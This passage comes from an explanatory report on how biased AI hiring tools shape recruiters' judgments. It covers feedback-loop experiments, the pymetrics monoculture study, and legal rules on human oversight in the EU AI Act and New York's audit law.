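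| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never had an AI | 4% | 6% |

The "20% wrong" message more than halved both kinds of error, but when the researchers compared the groups at each stage, the only significant difference was between "20% wrong" and no message in the second half of the assisted phase. No two groups differed significantly after the AI was removed. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups didn't differ significantly even while the AI was present, so the advice to emphasise a tool's errors over its accuracy is based on a trend that was not statistically significant.

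People who read nothing about the AI's accuracy gave the best estimate of how often it was wrong (22%, when the true figure was 17%), yet they followed its bad advice most. People can know an AI's overall error rate without knowing where the errors are.

The second experiment is the best evidence that warnings reduce errors. Warned participants made about half as many errors as unwarned participants, both with the AI and after it was removed, and the overall difference was significant (p = .005). In the third experiment, however, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice.

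After the AI was removed in the third experiment, warned participants had an error rate nine percentage points lower than unwarned participants and nine points higher than people who had never used the AI. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the inherited bias, mainly because only the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never used the AI. But the evidence that the warning reduced the bias is about as strong as the evidence that half of the bias remained.

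The warnings also didn't significantly change how people classified the evenly mixed samples. In the third experiment, participants who had used the AI leaned towards its earlier errors more than those who hadn't.

Warnings can also make people distrust good advice. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which a bias warning made people less likely to trust a fair model. Their own task could show little of this harm, because people could classify the samples well without help and lost little by ignoring correct advice.

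Nobody in these experiments learned which samples the AI got wrong. A more specific warning, such as telling recruiters that a tool underrates female surgeons, might work much better, but this has not been tested.

### A model that exaggerates a small bias

In the tissue experiments, the researchers chose which errors the AI would make. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) instead studied how a model can learn a bias from people, amplify it and pass it on to others, using experiments with 1,401 participants in total.

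In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers used those answers to train an image-recognition model. The model classified 65% of new groups as more sad, a bias of 15 percentage points compared with 3 for the people.

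The model exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy as well as biased. The most accurate way to predict a coin that lands heads 53% of the time is to say "heads" every time, so a slight tendency in the coin becomes 100% heads in the predictions. A model does something similar when the faces contain little information about how people will answer.

Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the model on two artificial sets of answers with the same 3-point bias. The model's bias stayed at 3 points when the answers were otherwise correct, but the model always answered "more sad" when they were otherwise random.

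This could happen in hiring, where recruiters often disagree about the same candidate. A model trained on inconsistent decisions that slightly favored men could favor men more than any of those recruiters did. It could avoid the problem by reporting probabilities, since "53% likely" accurately describes the coin. But an employer that applied a 50% cut-off to those probabilities would bring the problem back.

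### What new participants learned

Next, 50 new participants judged the faces, saw the model's answer after each judgment and could then change their own. The important measure is how often their first answer, given before they saw the model's, was "more sad". This rose from 49.9% before they started working with the model to an average of 56.3% while they worked with it, and it reached 61.4% in the last block.

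Participants had therefore changed how they judged new faces. On the weight-of-advice scale, their independent judgments moved about 0.4 of the way towards the model's bias on average and about 0.75 of the way by the end. A reviewer who rates candidates before seeing the AI's scores could drift in the same way.

To compare the AI with human advisers, the researchers replaced the model with people who had studied the first group's answers. These people answered "more sad" 55% of the time, so they hadn't significantly increased the bias. Two other groups received advice with a false label. The table shows how far participants' own answers moved towards "more sad", in percentage points.

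| Source of the advice | Participants believed it was AI | Participants believed it was human |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Other people | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The 0.9-point shift with human advisers was not significant, but the other three shifts were. Both the source of the advice and its label contributed, though the label mainly made the shift grow faster. Participants also changed their answer more often when they thought an AI disagreed with them (about 32% of the time, whether the adviser was actually an AI or a person) than when they thought a person did (11% to 17%).

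This differs from the Dutch experiments, in which people followed an algorithm and a human expert about equally. The tasks may explain the difference. A computer might plausibly be better than a stranger at averaging 12 faces in half a second, while the Dutch participants compared an algorithm with an expert.

The experiment also doesn't show that people learn an equal bias faster from machines. The human advisers were much less biased than the model, so participants had less bias to learn from them. A fair test would need human advisers who answered "more sad" 65% of the time, as consistently as the model did.

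### Accurate and inaccurate advice

In a second experiment, participants estimated what share of the dots moving across a screen were going right. One algorithm always gave the correct answer, and another overestimated the share by 25 percentage points on average. The accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while the biased one raised their estimates by about two points. In a follow-up where people worked only with the biased algorithm, the increase was five points and grew over time.

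A third algorithm made equally large errors, but in random directions, and it didn't bias people's estimates. So the pattern of a tool's errors matters as well as their size, as with the two models in the surgeon and paralegal tasks.

Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equally strong influence from both. Recruiters may misjudge a tool's influence on them in the same way.

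### Images of financial managers

The experiment closest to hiring used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions. Glickman and Sharot asked it for photos of a financial manager, and 85% of the images showed White men. Only about 44% of financial managers in the United States are men of any race.

A hundred participants first looked at sets of six real faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. Half then saw 100 sets of three AI-generated images of managers, each for a second and a half. The other half saw abstract patterns. Everyone then repeated the first task.

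| Participants saw | White men chosen before | White men chosen after |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated managers | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Abstract patterns | 28.4% | 27.3% |

The two groups' changes differed significantly (p = .02). Among people who saw the managers, the share of choices going to women of any race fell from 46% to 42%. Participants moved about a ninth of the way from their original choices to the program's 85%, so the program influenced them much less than the model did in the faces task.

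The result is evidence that AI output can shift a social judgment even when it doesn't recommend anyone. But guessing who holds a job is different from deciding whom to hire. A recruiter could believe most financial managers are White men and still assess candidates fairly, although that belief might make a White man seem the safer choice.

The comparison with abstract patterns shows that repeating the task didn't cause the change, but any set of photos showing mostly White men might have had the same effect. Participants who saw so many similar managers could also have guessed what the researchers expected. Glickman and Sharot say that researchers still need to test how long the induced bias lasts.

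### When decisions become training data

These experiments cover most of a feedback loop. A model trained on people's slightly biased decisions amplifies the bias, and its advice then shifts people's judgment. The loop closes when those people's decisions train the next model.

According to *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a hiring model trained on a company's records that contain few women in technical jobs may learn to treat the characteristics of past hires as signs of success and repeat the old pattern in new decisions.

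Missing data can make the problem worse. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that people give feedback only on the items a system recommends. In hiring, a company learns how well the people it hired perform, but not how well the rejected candidates would have done. If a model wrongly rejects a group, the company therefore gets little data that would reveal the error. If the company also tests the model on the new records, the test will have the same gap.

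A one-time correction may not be enough. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), methods for reducing bias can fail because their designers assume the system is stable, even though a model's decisions keep changing the data it later receives.

The company Jobindex trained its recommender on the replies of candidates whom recruiters had contacted. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* suggests that the model may have learned a bias from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos. But Jobindex never retrained the model during the study, so recruiters' new decisions couldn't feed back into it and make it more biased.

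Many tools built on general-purpose language models would also lack this direct loop, unless the vendor trains them on an employer's decisions or gives them access to records of past hires.

### How a bias could grow

An example with invented numbers shows how the loop could increase bias. Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers and recruiters give men 55% of the places, a bias of 5 percentage points. A model trained on those decisions multiplies the bias by 1.2, to 6 points. The recruiters' bias then moves halfway towards the model's, to 5.5 points, and their new decisions train the next version.

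If *b* is the current bias, *a* the model's multiplier and *w* the weight that recruiters give its advice, then:

$$\text{next bias} = b + w(ab-b) = b\,[1+w(a-1)]$$

With *a* at 1.2 and *w* at 0.5, each round multiplies the bias by 1.1. Five rounds multiply it by about 1.6.

| Rounds of retraining | Bias | Men's share of places | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 points | 55.0% | .82 |
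| 1 | 5.5 points | 55.5% | .80 |
| 2 | 6.1 points | 56.1% | .78 |
| 5 | 8.1 points | 58.1% | .72 |

No single round changes much, and a recruiter would be unlikely to notice the change, but the ratio falls below the .8 warning threshold after the second round.

The calculation assumes that recruiters fully inherit the bias, so each round starts from their most recent decisions. Suppose instead that they return to their original 5-point bias whenever they judge candidates without advice. In each round, they would then move halfway from 5 points to the bias in the latest model's recommendations. Their bias would rise to 5.5 points, then 5.8, and eventually level off at 6.25, whereas with full inheritance it would keep growing.

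That ceiling exists only when *a* multiplied by *w* is less than 1. Here the product is 0.6, but in the faces experiment it was about 2, because the model multiplied the original bias by five and people moved about 0.4 of the way towards the model's bias. If later models had enlarged the bias by the same factor, it would have kept growing until it could grow no further. Hiring models may behave very differently, so the faces task is a poor basis for predicting their effects.

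### What would stop the growth

The bias stops growing if the model no longer enlarges it. With a multiplier of 1, it stays the same. With a multiplier of 0.8 and the same weight of 0.5, it falls by a tenth each round and is about 41% smaller after five rounds. More consistent training data could lower the multiplier, since noise allowed the faces model to exaggerate the bias. For example, an employer could have several recruiters assess each candidate against the same criteria and train the model on their combined judgment.

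The growth would also stop if recruiters ignored the advice. Freezing the model would prevent a loop through retraining, but the model would still pass on its existing bias and could become out of date as jobs and applicants changed.

An employer could address the gap in the records by interviewing a small random sample of the candidates its tool had screened out. If many of them turned out to be strong, the employer could use those results to train the next model. The interviews would take time, and some would go to weak candidates.

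No hiring study described here measured the whole loop. Glickman and Sharot came closest in their faces task, but they didn't train a second model on the new participants' answers. A hiring study would have to follow the same company through several versions of its tool and record what recruiters choose both with and without its advice. An employer could start collecting this evidence by withholding AI recommendations from a random share of its vacancies. If the gender gap grew on those vacancies too, recruiters might be adopting the tool's bias, although changes in who applied could also explain the growth.

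## One vendor's recommendations across many employers

Many employers buy their screening tools from the same few vendors, so a bias in one tool can spread across companies. Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture. By May 2023, more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies used algorithms from the vendor HireVue.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied what a different vendor, pymetrics, recommended to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions.

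About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the tool recommended Black candidates much less often than the most-recommended group. Pooling the positions makes this pattern hard to see. People who applied to several positions also went without a recommendation for any of them more often than chance would predict. The records contain only the tool's recommendations, not the employers' hiring decisions.

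### From games to a label

Pymetrics assesses applicants with 12 or 16 short online games instead of resumes. The games measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks.

For each role, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The model then scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as "recommend". BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) uses essentially the same cut-off. On average, the tool recommended 58% of applicants.

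The employer received the result and decided whom to interview. Some employers preferred three colour-coded categories or five tiers, but the researchers analysed only "recommend" and "do not recommend".

Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. This assumption is reasonable for positions that averaged 2,404 applications each, since few employers could read them all. But they also cite research on smaller applicant pools in which people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

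### The racial gaps

The researchers looked for "adverse impact" in each position separately. They counted a position as having it if a group's impact ratio was below .8 and the gap was too large to be explained by chance. The ratio compares how often the tool recommended members of each group, not how often employers chose them.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
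| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

By the same test, the tool disadvantaged White applicants in only four of 877 positions. The gender results were much less worrying. The tool had an adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one.

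The 25.87% figure is a share of Black applicants' applications, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes it as a share of the applicants themselves. It doesn't mean that the tool rejected all of those applications. The last row of the table is a better guide to the size of the harm. Dividing the 11,513 missing recommendations by the 39,986 applications that Black applicants sent to those positions gives an average gap of 29 percentage points. The equivalent gap for Asian applicants is 25 points.

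These gaps can't be compared with the far smaller ones that recent audits found in language models, because those audits used otherwise identical resumes. Pymetrics made its recommendations without access to names or race, and its gaps arose because groups played the games differently.

Nobody knows why that led to such different recommendations. In *Q&A*, an interview published by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab (Smith, 2026), Bana guessed that some behaviours in the games act as proxies for race. One game measures risk tolerance with balloons, and someone living in poverty may have good reasons to be more cautious than someone who has never missed a meal. Bana also pointed out that the models learn from each company's existing staff, who may not be very diverse. Pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it, so either its method is too weak or the real applicants differ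 from the people it tests on.

About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the researchers expect that they undercounted the affected applications. They are probably right, but the ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race scored differently from those who didn't. Many applicants also lived outside the United States. For positions abroad, .8 is only a convenient benchmark, because the American rule may not apply there.

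### How pooling hides a gap

Researchers at pymetrics had pooled applications from all positions and found no difference large enough to attract legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues pooled their applications and found the same. The tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. Relative to White applicants, the impact ratios were about .90 for Black applicants and .91 for Asian applicants.

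A small example with invented numbers shows how both results can be true. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for an analyst post and a warehouse post:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 35 of 100 (35%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | .58 |
| Warehouse | 180 of 300 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 215 of 400 (54%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | .90 |

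The pooled ratio looks fine because most applications were for the warehouse post, where there was no gap. Black applicants for the analyst post were still at a disadvantage.

Something similar seems to have happened at pymetrics. A 29-point gap in about 26% of Black applicants' applications comes to only 7.5 points when spread over all of them. Stanford HAI instead explains the result by describing a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and White applicants for finance jobs, so that the two biases cancel out. Bana told Smith this was roughly the pattern they found. Some cancelling may have happened, but the tool rarely put White applicants at a large disadvantage, so dilution probably explains more of the difference.

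Pooling can also produce a false alarm. If Black applicants apply more often to positions where the tool recommends few people of any race, the pooled figures will show a gap even though the tool recommends each group at the same rate within every position.

Auditors therefore need the figures for each position, although the results will be noisy for positions with few applicants. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official guidance for New York City's audit law seems to call for auditors to merge a vendor's data across positions and even employers. An employer that asks a vendor for an audit could get a clean result but learn little from it about the model it is buying.

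### The vendor's response and the yardstick

Harver, which bought pymetrics in 2022, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment on the study for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026). Marketplace couldn't reach pymetrics for *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds* (2026). Harver (2022) called pymetrics "the leader in unbiased soft skills assessments" when it announced the purchase. In *Understanding Your Assessment*, a public summary of the tool's audits, Harver says that a yearly independent audit "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant".

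That is more than an impact ratio can show. Raghavan and Kim (2026) note that many people who build hiring algorithms use the four-fifths rule to measure compliance with discrimination law. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, summarises an article that describes the rule as an unsophisticated tool that catches some practices it shouldn't and misses others it should.

The same objection limits the conclusions one can draw against pymetrics. A ratio below .8 can justify an investigation, but an employer may still be able to defend its procedure. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have met the employers' needs equally well.

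### Turned down everywhere

Employers that use the same vendor may judge an applicant on the same evidence, so an applicant rejected by one may have less chance of a different decision from the next. The vendor Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who applies again within that time does not take a second test. In 42 cases, employers shared the same model, which would give an applicant the same score at each company. Few people applied to two employers that shared a model, but different models can also weigh the same game results in similar ways.

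The researchers call it systemic rejection when a person gets "do not recommend" for every position they apply to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. (Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4% is about 21 people.)

To find out how much of this was chance, the researchers calculated how often it would happen if the decisions were independent. For one applicant, the calculation multiplies the rejection rates of the positions they applied to:

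$$P(\text{rejected everywhere}) = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_k$$

If every position rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average in these data, someone who applied to four positions would have about a 3% chance of being rejected from all of them. The observed rate was 10%, but this comparison is rough because rejection rates differed between positions. When the researchers used each position's own rate, they still found more systemic rejection than expected for every number of applications they examined.

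This doesn't yet show that the shared vendor was responsible. Some applicants are stronger than others, so employers' decisions would be correlated even if none of them used pymetrics.

Bommasani and colleagues address this by applying their method to the field experiment with about 83,000 applications that Gao and colleagues cite. The rate of systemic rejection in that experiment was close to what independent decisions would produce. For example, 28.9% of applicants with four applications received only rejections, compared with an expected 33.3%. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the excess at pymetrics may be specific to centralised screening.

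The comparison is weaker than it looks because the applicants in the field experiment were fictitious, and its designers had tried to make their resumes equally appealing. Bommasani and colleagues counted resumes as the same person if they shared a name and certain other characteristics, even though the resumes weren't identical. Each applicant therefore had few consistent strengths or weaknesses for employers to agree about, so we would expect employers' decisions to be nearly independent even if they have similar tastes. A better test would follow the same real applicants through tools from several vendors.

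In a simulation, the researchers ran 939 real applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. When the researchers limited each person to models connected to the ones they had actually applied to, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection, meaning rejection by every model, below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

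### An illustration with four employers

How much a shared recommendation matters depends on what reviewers do with it. Imagine one applicant who applies to four employers and has a 50% chance of rejection at each. (The numbers are invented, and all four employers use the same model.)

If the reviewers judge independently, the chance that all four reject the applicant is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If they all follow the same recommendation, the chance is 50%.

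Now suppose each reviewer follows the recommendation half the time and otherwise judges independently. After a "do not recommend", each reviewer rejects the applicant with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. After a "recommend", the probability is 0.25. Since the two labels are equally likely, the chance of four rejections is:

$$0.5 \times 0.75^4 + 0.5 \times 0.25^4 \approx 0.16$$

| What the reviewers do | Chance of rejection at each employer | Rejected by all four | Accepted by all four |
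|---|---|---|---|
| Judge independently | 50% | 6% | 6% |
| Follow the shared recommendation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Follow it half the time | 50% | 16% | 16% |

Each employer's rejection rate is the same in every row, so no employer could discover the problem from its own records. The last column shows that under monoculture some applicants also do well everywhere.

If reviewers use their own judgment half the time and follow the recommendation the other half, the chance of four rejections rises less than a quarter as much as it does when they always follow it. But if they followed it 80% of the time, close to the weight that people gave severely biased advice in the University of Washington experiment, the chance would be 33%.

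All of this assumes that reviewers see the applicant. If the software hides everyone it doesn't recommend, those applicants are rejected by all four employers, even if the reviewers make their decisions independently.

### Rejections, jobs and hires

The illustration also leaves out competition for jobs. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, written before the pymetrics results appeared, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) use this competition to challenge the general worry about systemic exclusion. Suppose two companies each hire one of three candidates, and both use an algorithm that ranks them A, B, C. The first company hires A. The second can no longer hire A, so it hires B, even though the same algorithm led the first company to reject B. One person is left without a job, just as if the companies had used different algorithms.

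With a fixed number of jobs, monoculture changes who goes without work but not how many people do. Hedden and Raghavan add that monoculture doesn't necessarily make it more likely that a whole racial or gender group is excluded, since that depends on how biased the available algorithms are. They also think discrimination could be easier to find when every decision comes from one ranking.

This is a good reason not to read the 10% figure as a rise in unemployment. But if employers keep using the same ranking, the people at the bottom could lose out each time they look for work, and a few long spells of unemployment may do more damage than many short ones.

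Whether pymetrics affected anyone's employment depends on what employers did with its recommendations. Suppose that, for the analyst post in the earlier example, reviewers working alone would advance half of each group. If they gave the recommendations a weight of 1, they would advance 35% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants, an impact ratio of .58. At a weight of 0.5 the ratio would be .77, and at 0.25 it would be .88, above the warning threshold. Reviewers could also add their own bias, as managers at the Swedish food retailer seem to have done.

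To measure how the recommendations actually affect employers' decisions, researchers would need to link them to records of whom the employers interviewed and hired. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, but Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access to hiring algorithms.

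## Legal requirements for human oversight, and an experiment that tested them

Some laws on AI in hiring require a human reviewer as a safeguard against a biased tool. Others regulate a tool less, or not at all, if a person makes the decision. Both approaches assume that the reviewer's judgment is reasonably independent of the tool's.

The European Union's AI Act mostly takes the first approach, although its rules for hiring tools won't apply until December 2027. New York City's audit law leaves out tools that employers give little formal weight. The European Commission's research service tested human oversight with 1,411 professionals. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, but they didn't follow either very much.

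### What the AI Act asks of reviewers

The AI Act classes most software that screens or ranks job applicants as "high-risk". Employers may still use it, but both the company that supplies it (the provider) and the employer (the deployer) have extra duties. Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

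Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to act on. Article 26 requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

People who know about automation bias can still be swayed by it, and general warnings had mixed results in the tissue-sample experiments. Article 14 also does not require a test of whether reviewers catch biased recommendations, so an employer could train its recruiters and give them an override button without learning whether they use it well.

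An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Adding a token human reviewer may not be enough to avoid this rule. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency Schufa that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The case was about lending, but the same reasoning could apply to a recruiter who nearly always follows a score.

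### Which hiring tools are exempt

Article 6 exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the main condition, that a system poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider must also show that the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
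- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them.
- It prepares material for an assessment.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't exempt a system from high-risk classification "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. A screening tool therefore doesn't qualify for an exemption just because a recruiter makes the final choice.

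The exemption is also unavailable to any system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work. Tools that score resumes fit this definition almost exactly.

The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site, gives examples of how this would work in hiring:

| What the tool does | High-risk? | Main reason |
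|---|---|---|
| Ranks candidates for recruiters, who can override it | Yes | Its scores are a primary input to the decision |
| Scores applicants' answers to decide who gets an interview | Yes | It does the core work of evaluation |
| Gives applicants a risk score from background checks | Yes | It profiles people and heavily influences who advances |
| Organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search | No | It has a limited task and no material effect on selection |
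| Checks professional licences against an official register | No | It only confirms a fact |
| Looks for bias in anonymised past decisions | No | It doesn't affect current candidates |

The first example resembles the setup of most of the hiring experiments. The Commission's view fits their results, since a tool can change who gets selected even if recruiters are free to ignore it.

The CV database is a harder case because its effect on selection depends on how well the software organises the CVs. If the software misreads foreign qualifications, for instance, some applicants may never appear in a recruiter's search. The Commission assumes in its example that organising CVs has no material effect on selection.

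The guidelines are still a draft, and the final version won't be binding. The European Commission notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers make the first assessment of their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk rules for hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before then, the EU published an amending law that postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance. Until the new date, European employers have no duties under Articles 14 and 26, although discrimination and data protection law still apply to them.

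Older tools may remain exempt for longer, because a system on the market before a cut-off date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The Commission's draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, the date the duties were originally due to start.

The amending law also weakens a general duty to train staff. Providers and employers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

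The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The new law extends this permission to employers that use those systems, because the way an employer uses a tool can also cause bias. This change could help employers find bias, since they need such data to compare selection rates before and after human review.

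### How New York's law measures influence

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools, publish a summary and notify candidates. It sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool that does badly in its audit. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) uses the law as an example of a mismatch between responsibility and control. All its duties fall on employers, but vendors can decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

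The law covers a tool only if the employer uses its score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision making. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined this phrase in its 2023 rules. An employer meets the definition if it does any of the following:

- It relies solely on the tool's output.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
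- It uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

The law therefore covers an employer that lets software reject everyone below a cut-off without considering anything else, but it may not cover one that treats the score as one of several criteria and gives it no more weight than the others.

The formal weight of a tool's score can be a poor measure of its influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer gives the score 30% of the weight, a recruiter's rating 35% and a skills test 35%. The employer doesn't need an audit because the score doesn't have the most weight. But the recruiter sees the score before rating the candidate and moves the rating halfway towards it, which raises the score's effective weight to 47.5%.

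If *f* is the formal weight of the score, *h* the weight of the recruiter's rating and *w* the weight of advice, the score's real influence is:

$$\text{effective weight} = f + wh = 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.35 = 0.475$$

The score now determines almost half of the result, more than the skills test (35%) or the recruiter's own judgment (17.5%). If the tool rates one of two equal candidates 20 points higher, that candidate finishes 9.5 points ahead, instead of six if the recruiter hadn't seen the scores. An employer could prevent this by collecting recruiters' ratings before showing them the scores, but the city's definition doesn't require that.

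### Compliance in New York

Few employers have published audits. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite a study in which researchers checked 391 employers and found the required reports at only 18, or about 5%. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because a missing audit is ambiguous. The employer may be breaking the law, may not use AI, or may have concluded that its tool doesn't substantially assist its decisions. Employers make that last judgment themselves, so outsiders can't tell which explanation applies.

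An analysis of 116 published audits, also cited by Sharma and Molamohammadi, found missing demographic data, unclear methods and unsuitable measures. Some audits reported the demographic makeup of the candidates who advanced instead of comparing how often the tool filtered out qualified candidates from each demographic group. Pooling results across positions can also hide a gap in individual positions.

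The New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. These weren't confirmed violations, but the difference suggests that the city missed many cases.

Even with perfect compliance, an audit of the tool's recommendations doesn't show what recruiters do with them. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that regulations don't make clear whether employers should measure fairness at screening, interview or final hiring.

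### A vendor whose tool recommends

American discrimination law doesn't require a human reviewer, but a vendor may argue that it isn't liable because the employer makes the final decision. The main test of that argument is *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software. Workday said that employers, not Workday, made the hiring decisions.

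In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's claims of disparate impact to proceed, meaning claims that a practice harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. She accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because, by Mobley's account, its software took part in decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Mobley had received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which made it plausible that no person had read his application.

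In May 2025, the judge allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, but they suggest that calling an output a "recommendation" won't automatically protect a vendor. However, Mobley alleged that the software also rejected people, so a vendor whose tool only sorts a list that recruiters then read might have a stronger defence.

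California has gone further. Its civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, cover systems that help people make employment decisions as well as systems that make the decisions themselves. The state's privacy rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. But human review counts as involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that they advanced an AI agent's choices "almost blindly", which might not meet that standard.

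Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2024, used a different test. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision, even if a person made the decision. It also let people appeal an unfavourable decision, with human review where technically feasible.

California's privacy standard comes closest to describing what a useful reviewer does. A reviewer could still meet all three conditions and pass on the tool's bias, because they can read each resume carefully without knowing that the tool favours one group.

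### The European Commission's experiment

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested human oversight directly in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. They work for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well at the sums (the "hiring" task) and who would repay the most (the "lending" task).

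The researchers trained two models for each task. The fair AI used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire. The other, which they call "generic" or "discriminatory", also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Human resources staff chose whom to hire and bankers chose whom to lend to, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers assigned 460 participants to work without AI, 474 with the fair AI and 477 with the discriminatory one.

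The two groups with AI saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each of the applicant's characteristics. The researchers also told both groups how their AI worked, and told people using the discriminatory AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Most employers would know much less about a tool they had bought.

The "fair" AI was fair only in the sense that it didn't use gender or nationality. The researchers removed these two characteristics after they tried to correct for both biases together and couldn't get satisfactory results. A model that still uses income can put women at a disadvantage if they earn less on average.

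### How often professionals followed the AI

Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one, though the researchers had predicted they would follow it more.

If participants would otherwise have chosen each applicant half the time, 55% corresponds to a weight of advice of about 0.1, far lower than in the University of Washington experiment. The European professionals saw six characteristics with grades and may have had firm ideas about which ones mattered.

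The Commission's publicity can give a misleading impression of this result. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) correctly says overseers were "just as likely" to follow either kind of AI, but doesn't mention how little they followed either. The Lab's earlier summary, *Fair decision making* (2024), does say that they "largely ignored AI advice".

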